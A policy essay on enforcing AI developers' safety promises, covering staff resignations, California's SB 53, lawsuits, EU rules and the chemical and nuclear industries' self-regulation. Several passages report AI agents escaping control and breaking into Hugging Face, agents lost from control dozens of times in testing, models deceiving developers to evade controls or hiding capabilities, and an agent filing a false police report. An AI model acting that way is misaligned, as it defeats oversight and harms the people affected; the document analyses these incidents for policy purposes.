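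OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply. OpenAI's training pause that summer was a response to the Hugging Face attack. In September Amodei proposed ways for the industry to slow down, and in November Anthropic delayed its next model. Having so many staff on record in favour may have made this easier for him, but as a signatory he evidently already held similar views. The White House Accord of September does not deal with speed, so it did not give the letter's signatories what they had asked for.

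The endorsements did not reassure everyone. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* cited an Axios report that multiple employees at frontier companies feared executives would choose profit over safety when deciding whether to release their newest models.

### Resigning alone

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June 2026 over the Pentagon contract, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that Turner said senior managers had insisted Google would not sign it. Their resignations did not get Google to give up the contract.

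Kirsch and Liguori did win a change to Google's contracts. Their own contracts barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and on 21 October both made this public. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Kirsch had complained about the clause in a formal whistleblowing disclosure in September, without result. On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. By 3 November Google had removed the lifelong ban from new contracts, and by December it was considering changing existing ones too. Google gave up very little by dropping the clause, which probably explains why two people could win this but not the end of a military contract.

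Coxon made no demand that Anthropic could have met. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with rivals, but feared that it would have to. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The resignation is not known to have changed Anthropic's policy.

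An employee who shares evidence without resigning may lose her job anyway. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, alleging that they had given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports OpenAI's claim that they had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI did not say what the information was, so outsiders can't tell whether it revealed a danger. SB 53 would not have protected a disclosure to an outside group.

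### Does competition for staff favour safety?

If good researchers prefer careful employers, a company that breaks its promises should find it harder to hire them. Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. But he joined about three months after Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Researchers can only choose among existing employers, so a company can attract them by looking safer than its rivals, even if it has broken some promises.

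A careless company can also pay more. Altman claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher who joins a faster company may speed it up further. Microsoft's 2023 offer to hire OpenAI's staff would have let them continue much the same work outside the nonprofit board's control.

Protest resignations can leave a company with fewer people willing to object. Suppose 30 of its 100 researchers would refuse to work on an untested model. If 20 of them resign, 10 of the remaining 80 would refuse, so the share falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent. Objectors may do more good by staying and organising, unless resigning would slow the company down or help them persuade a government to act.

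Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff at rival companies could organise together. If OpenAI's managers insisted on a hard-to-monitor design because Anthropic would otherwise build it first, OpenAI's staff could refuse and ask Anthropic's staff to do the same. American competition law gives unions more freedom to make such deals than it gives companies. But unions can lose that freedom if they combine with employers to restrict competition, so a plan that executives quietly encouraged would be legally risky. An agreement between staff at the two companies would also not stop a third company, whose staff had not organised, from building the design.

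### Safety promises in employment contracts

An employee can sue over a safety promise in her own contract much more easily than a member of the public can sue over a pledge. For example, her contract could say that she may refuse to work on a release until the company completes the tests in its safety framework, and that she will keep her unvested shares if the company dismisses her for refusing. The researcher with $9 million still to vest would then have a substantial claim. But a court would normally award her money and probably would not stop the release. A member of the public could not sue under the contract unless it gave outsiders that right.

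A collective agreement could protect many employees at once. In the United States, a union can sue in federal court if an employer breaks one, although most agreements send disputes to arbitration first. However, an employer usually has no duty to bargain over which products it makes. British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it is in writing and says that it is. Terms that suit an individual employment contract can still bind the employer through that contract. A DeepMind researcher might therefore be able to sue to enforce a right to refuse work, but probably not over Google's failure to set up an ethics body.

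A company could also agree that staff's unvested shares will vest immediately if it releases a model without the promised tests. If 200 employees held an average of $9 million each in unvested shares, the company would have to hand over $1.8 billion in shares early. At Gan's price of nearly $14 billion a month, that is worth about four days' lead, so a company that could save two weeks by skipping the tests would still gain more than it lost. The term would also reward employees for a breach, including those who run the tests, so someone with nothing to gain would have to decide whether a breach had occurred.

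## California's SB 53 and other laws that make published frameworks binding

An employee can sue only over the promises in her own contract, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has let the state act on a company's public safety promises. Each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and must not make materially false statements about following it. The state does not write or approve these frameworks.

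The California Legislature found in *SB 53* (2025) that major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little to protect the public.

### Who has to do what

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

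| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on catastrophic risk and follow it | Large developers | Review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments and outsiders' part in them | On or before the day of release |
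| Send the state summaries of the risks from models used inside the company | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers | Always |

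The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the use of models inside the company. The law sets no minimum for any of them, so a company could arguably meet the outside assessment requirement by writing that it consults outside experts "where appropriate".

SB 53 improves on the Seoul commitments by making a late transparency report a breach. The Seoul commitments let Google publish a model card three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under SB 53, Google might still have argued that the release was experimental, because the duty to report does not apply when a company shares a model mainly to develop or evaluate it. But that would be hard to argue about a model the general public was using.

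The rules on incidents are narrow. A critical safety incident generally requires a death, an injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but as far as is known, they caused none of these. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may have had to report the attack under that category, but it could have disputed whether the category applied.

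Only the attorney general can collect the fines, which depend on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million each. The fines apply only to large developers. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had almost no revenue would still have to report incidents and tell the truth about its models, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

The law also does little to help the attorney general discover a breach. The state can pass on reports from employees, and anyone may report an incident, but no outsider routinely checks whether a company follows its framework. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed.

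### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and said in the model's safety report that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but applied the rating as a precaution.

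OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for this rating. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, these included training the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and using automatic monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against people who misuse the model, but the dispute was about safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

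The Midas Project, a campaign group, said that the framework required those safeguards for any model with a High cybersecurity rating and that OpenAI appeared not to have them in place. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked that ability.

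Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model already had the top scores on tests of how well AI completes tasks on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts.

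There are two disagreements. A judge could settle the first, about what the sentence means, by reading the framework. The second is about what the model can do, and OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests and interpreted the results. Even if OpenAI is right about the sentence, an outsider has little chance of showing that it was wrong about the model.

The ambiguity could help either side. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against whoever wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are reluctant to impose penalties for breaking an unclear rule. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. It has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework, so OpenAI could not defend such a failure just by showing that it sincerely misread its own framework.

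OpenAI's clarification is troubling whichever reading of its framework is correct. If a developer can explain what its framework means in the same report that announces a release, it can adjust the promise to fit the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. SB 53 only partly prevents such adjustments, because a company has 30 days after making a material change to publish it.

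The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has taken no publicly known action on the allegation since. The lack of public action doesn't show that OpenAI complied, because the office may have judged other cases a better use of its lawyers' time than one worth at most $1 million per violation.

### California's case over Hugging Face

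The attack on Hugging Face got a much stronger response. Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the model behind it seemed to meet OpenAI's own definition of Critical cyber capability, and that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level before development could continue. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed. If they are right, this breach would be more serious than the one alleged in February. SB 53 would apply even though the model was unreleased, because it also requires frameworks to cover internal use.

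Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, and sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company's models.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, even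 a state with subpoena power had trouble finding out what happened inside a developer.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the case seemed to single out the company over a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

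The allegation about internal policies sounds like a breach of SB 53, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state brought its two claims under older laws. One bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which are activities that endanger a whole community. These laws have advantages over SB 53, which provides only a fine for a developer's breach. Under the older laws, the state can ask a judge to order secure testing and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The nuisance claim also doesn't require the state to show that OpenAI broke a promise.

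The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each loss of control counts as one, two defendants would owe a combined $400,000 for 80 of them. If each misled customer counts as one, a single defendant would owe $2.5 billion for a million customers. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted each misleading communication separately.

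Unfair-competition law may also let outsiders enforce a framework. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, had prepared their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, including a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police.

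Private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair-competition law must show that they lost money or property. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by letting an organisation count the staff time it spent responding to a harmful practice. California courts have let people bring unfair-competition claims based on statutes they could not enforce directly. A group might therefore ask a judge to make a developer follow its own published framework, even though only the attorney general can collect SB 53's fines. Developers would reply that the legislature deliberately left enforcement to one official, and it is hard to say who would win.

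### A reason to promise less

Suppose one company promises to run 40 named tests before every release, its rival promises "appropriate testing", and each runs 37 tests. The first company has broken its framework three times and could owe $3 million, while the second has probably not broken its framework at all. A lawyer would therefore advise the first company to remove the list of tests from its framework.

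Johnston summarized SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", along with being honest about the plan and not violating it. The law penalizes a company for violating its plan but lets it weaken the plan at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and gave competition as its reason. There is no evidence that the law caused the change, but it would not have prevented it.

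Anthropic had separated its legal duties from the policy that contained the pledge. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it said might go beyond the law or differ from it. The compliance framework covers the subjects California lists, such as how Anthropic assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The three promises that depend on rivals are in the voluntary policy. The state could fine Anthropic for breaking one of them, as a failure to follow its compliance framework, only if that framework contained the same promise.

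OpenAI has less separation between its main safety policy and the framework that the law makes binding. The Midas Project based its allegation on that policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to Nolan, the company disputed what the document meant but did not dispute that the law applied to it.

Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the binding framework has an advantage. If a company could be fined for failing to follow any part of its voluntary policy, its lawyers would probably remove the ambitious parts, and outsiders would learn less about what the company hopes to do. But people who have heard that California made frameworks binding may assume that this includes the better-known voluntary policy. The ban on false statements offers some protection, since it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have followed its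 voluntary policy, knowing that it hadn't, could still be fined.

SB 53 also preserves exceptions that depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's framework contains one, and OpenAI could use it to lower its safeguards and still comply with the law. A law that makes each lab keep to the speed it chose would not stop the race in Gan's model, although it may make the labs' promises to one another more believable.

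A stricter common standard would help more, and OpenAI has asked for one. In August it said SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. That may well be part of the motive, but it is a weak objection to the standard unless the rules are expensive in ways that do little for safety.

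### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, is close to SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, but they have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

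The ban would have applied regardless of what a company had promised, so a company could not have avoided it by writing a weaker framework. Developers objected that nobody could know in advance what a court would call unreasonable. The objection is fair, though courts routinely apply the same term to the conduct of drivers and doctors.

Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement that California removed from SB 53. An auditor with access to a company's test records could discover that it had run only 37 of its 40 promised tests, which the public would otherwise learn only from a leak. But audits can also give companies more reason to promise less, because an audit against a vague framework is easier to pass, so the audit needs a standard that the company did not write.

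Two California bills deal with outside checks on AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. This would reward developers for accepting outside standards, but they might choose the most lenient certifier, much as banks shopped for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. It would not by itself have required developers to hire an auditor.

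### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that sign it write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, and report on each model before releasing it in Europe. In particular, they must consider the dangers of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

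OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply either way, so Meta has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

This makes a thin framework much less useful to a company. In California, a developer that promised little and did little might have complied with the law, but in Europe it would still have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risk. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. No fines for breaching these duties are publicly known, so companies can't yet tell how strictly the Commission will judge their work.

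The difference in fines is enormous. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximums are as follows.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002 per cent | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act, after a first violation | $3 million per violation | 0.006 per cent | About half an hour |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 3 per cent, or $1.5 billion | 11 days |

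For a company that only just counts as large in California, with revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours' worth. Relative to revenue, the American fines are heaviest for the smallest companies they cover. At Gan's price of nearly $14 billion for a month's lead, no state fine in the table would stop a lab from racing, and the European maximum equals only about three days of lead. A company might still fear a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules, because it could lose customers and staff.

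### What a company tells its investors

A developer that sells shares to the public becomes much more liable for what it says. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration documents, which include the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or were misleading because they left out a fact. Buyers do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them, although they generally have to prove intent or recklessness for statements it makes after the offering.

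Suppose a developer sells 100 million shares at $100 each, and its prospectus claims that it completed every test in its framework before each release. A newspaper then reveals that the developer skipped several tests, and the price falls to $80. Buyers could claim up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The developer could reduce that amount by showing that other news caused part of the fall.

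The Securities and Exchange Commission has brought a similar case over aircraft safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first of the plane's two fatal crashes. Boeing did not admit or deny the findings.

Anthropic's amended prospectus already includes a safety statement, which announced that the company had met its threshold for automated research. Buyers might have a claim if that statement omitted something important about how Anthropic reached its conclusion. But Anthropic based the conclusion partly on expectations about future models. The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that an honestly held opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company hides facts about the basis for it.

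Courts also tend to dismiss claims over general statements such as "safety is our priority", reasoning that no sensible investor relies on them. Companies' lawyers know this and usually add warnings that the company may change its policies or fail to follow them. Going public therefore gives a developer another reason to make its safety statements accurate, but also to keep them vague.

Securities law protects people from losing money on shares, not from dangerous models. If a company skipped its tests, beat its rivals to market and saw its shares rise, its investors would have no loss to claim. SB 53, by contrast, does not count a fall in the value of shares towards the $1 billion of damage that makes a risk catastrophic.

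### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal one, which is called pre-emption. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes as aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and put some states' broadband funding at risk.

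An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. To override one, the administration needs a statute from Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling, and it does not appear to have obtained any of these against SB 53. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In late summer 2026, he also joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate the largest developers.

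Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law, since fifty different frameworks and reporting deadlines would take up time that staff could spend on safety. Little would be lost if Congress replaced the state laws with strong duties of its own. But if it only cancelled them, American developers could break their frameworks without a state fine, and the public would depend on federal deception law, investors and whatever general state laws survived.

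SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer may then choose to follow the federal standard instead. That standard can be a voluntary guidance document, but a developer that chose it and then ignored it would be breaking California law. SB 53's requirements also do not apply where they strictly conflict with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so the federal government can exempt one company from parts of the law through a contract, without a vote in Congress.

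## Chemicals and nuclear power: two industries that policed themselves

If neither the states nor the federal government makes AI companies keep their safety promises, the companies will have to police themselves, as the White House Accord expects them to. American chemical companies and nuclear utilities each tried this after a disaster at one company made the public distrust the whole industry. The nuclear industry appears to have done much better.

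### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1985, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the industry's main American trade association, adopted it at the end of the decade. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, and that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. An accident at one company could therefore harm more careful companies too.

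Every CMA member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment.

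The CMA could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but at the time of the study it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because competition law limits how far rivals may go in punishing one another.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox asked whether a programme like this could work without penalties. Companies might accept the rules on paper and gain a better reputation without doing the work. But embarrassment in front of other executives, new habits and shared know-how might change companies' behaviour anyway.

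They used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To compare different chemicals, they weighted each one in inverse proportion to the smallest accidental spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and branch of the industry.

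In 1990, members polluted more than comparable non-members. King and Lenox suspect that weak performers used the programme to hide among better companies. The evidence for that motive is thin, because the programme was compulsory for all CMA members, and many of the dirtier companies had probably joined the CMA before the programme existed. King and Lenox found no sign of dirty companies rushing to join later, but the programme clearly did not keep poor performers out.

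Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar facilities. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, so it had limited statistical power. The study gives good reason to doubt that Responsible Care sped up its members' progress, and weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

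Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members kept improving at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outside pressure towards companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or already made the cheapest cuts.

### What outside certification changed

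In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, called 192 participating facilities and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded and that 17 per cent of those, or about 19 facilities, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the required information.

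From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, made every member get certification from an independent body and renew it every three years. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

Later results were less encouraging. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' accidents after certification began with the change at non-members over the same years, and found no significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no significant effect on emissions at 821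 plants. There may still have been some effect, and the data end after only two rounds of certification, but these results weaken the case that adding an auditor will fix a weak promise.

One likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices. A company that set itself an easy target and met it could presumably pass.

The programme may have done more for safety in its early years. Li and colleagues (2014) cite research that found participants had fewer accidents than non-participants between 1988 and 2001, but their own analysis found no significant benefit from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that all facilities have their own reasons to prevent accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. Similarly, AI companies have a strong commercial reason to stop thieves from copying their model weights, but less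 reason to worry about harm to strangers.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel President Carter set up. One of INPO's founders told the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". INPO was meant to hold plants to a higher standard than the law did.

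A team of INPO staff and experts from other utilities inspects each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards, and rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the findings in person. At a closed annual meeting, INPO shows the chief executives how each company has done. One chief executive told Claims Journal that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately".

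A bad rating can also cost a plant money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own jointly, insures their plants against damage. As a condition of insurance, it asked utilities to have INPO send it their evaluation reports. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that a plant's rating is one factor in its premium. The blogger Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. American reactors must have insurance to operate, so a refusal could shut one down.

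Utilities also share the cost of harm to the public, because the Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor owner to contribute if an accident costs more than the operator's liability policy covers. Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with INPO's creation. But in 1979 the most an owner could owe was $5 million per reactor for each accident. Utilities probably had more to fear from the public turning against nuclear power.

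INPO's president, Jim Ellis, told the oil spill commission in 2010 that the average reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and that workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO may not have caused all of this improvement. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and plants had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, since they sell more electricity when they keep running.

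### Peach Bottom

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), a study of INPO, uses the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to show how INPO's pressure works. The title refers to every utility's dependence on the worst of them. The fullest record of the case is a letter dated 11 January 1988 from Zack Pate, then INPO's president, to the board of Philadelphia Electric, which operated the plant. Philadelphia Electric's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

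INPO's inspectors found declining standards at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later, they rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive, sent a team back to check on progress, and met privately with him and Austin. The plant kept running throughout, and its rating improved from 5 to 4 in late 1986.

The company had hired six General Electric engineers as contractors to make the control-room crews more professional. The engineers told managers what they were seeing and, when that changed nothing, went to the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987. People the company later interviewed described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep. INPO's inspectors had noticed poor discipline, but nothing in Pate's letter suggests that they had caught anyone sleeping. Operators presumably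 behaved better when inspectors were in the room.

INPO became much more forceful after the shutdown. In December 1987 the company refused to show it the interview records. The company gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. In a letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management for it. He provided a copy for every director and asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin told the NRC that management accepted full responsibility. Austin and the chief executive left within months, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

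Two years of private warnings from the company's peers achieved little. The letter had more effect because it went to people who could dismiss the managers, raise the company's insurance costs or keep the reactors shut down. The plant was also already shut, and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. If both reactors had been running and earning money, the board might have found Pate easier to ignore.

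The NRC was also an imperfect backstop. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) argued that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC lacked "either the resources or the commitment to do the job".

### Why INPO had more force

| Question | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Whom did companies owe the promise to? | The trade association and, loosely, the public | The other utilities, through INPO |
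| What counted as a breach? | Hard to say, because companies set their own targets | Falling short of INPO's standards, which a poor rating made plain |
| Who could see one? | Mainly the company, which assessed itself | Inspectors, other chief executives and the insurer, but not the public |
| What would follow? | Embarrassment, offers of help and, in theory, expulsion | Pressure from peers, higher insurance costs and possibly a report to the NRC, which could close the plant |

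Both industries suffered when one company had an accident, so shared damage cannot explain the whole difference. It may have been a stronger motive in nuclear power, where the reaction to Three Mile Island stopped the industry from expanding for three decades. King and Lenox add that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by influencing public opinion instead of reducing pollution. INPO could not do that, because its rules forbid it to advocate for nuclear power.

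King and Lenox attribute much of INPO's success to the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". With only two industries to compare, nobody can be sure which of their several differences mattered most. But the chemical industry later added outside inspectors without adding a regulator that could close a plant for failing the programme, and researchers could not detect any benefit. INPO's inspections are therefore unlikely to have achieved as much without the NRC.

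### What AI companies could copy

American nuclear utilities hardly competed in the 1980s. Most had a monopoly in their own area, and state regulators set their prices. When Peach Bottom closed, its customers could not switch to a utility in Ohio, so other utilities did not benefit from its troubles and could help it without losing business.

AI companies may gain from a rival's accident. Suppose an accident at one developer leads to new rules that cost each of its rivals $1 billion, but also brings each of them $3 billion in business from the developer's former customers. Each rival comes out $2 billion ahead and has little reason to pay for inspections that would have prevented the accident. No company would gain from a catastrophe big enough to ruin everyone, but the labs in Gan's model race even when they face that prospect.

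Experts also regard competition itself as a serious danger. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave a 16.6 per cent probability that competition between developers or states would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. They judged AI developers and governments the most responsible for dealing with AI's risks but users and the public the most exposed to them, whereas a nuclear utility that has a meltdown at least loses its own reactor.

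Competition would also make peer inspection harder. INPO's visiting experts take useful techniques home to their own plants, which is a benefit when the plants don't compete. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic could do the same with its training methods. When the oil industry considered copying INPO, Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised similar worries about company secrets. It also raised worries about competition law, which is less of a problem for regulated utilities. AI companies would therefore need inspectors who don't work for a rival but have as much access as INPO's inspectors do.

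In other respects, AI looks more like nuclear power than oil does. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that only 26 utilities owned American reactors, while the oil industry had many more companies and more varied technology. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, and their models have much in common. The developers could also set up an inspectorate that is forbidden to lobby, which would avoid one weakness of Responsible Care.

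Agreeing on a standard would be harder. INPO's inspectors knew from decades of experience what a well-run plant looks like, and could count a plant's shutdowns. AI developers have no comparable record, and their methods change every few months. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether the inspections were working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to report their emissions, and they warned that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

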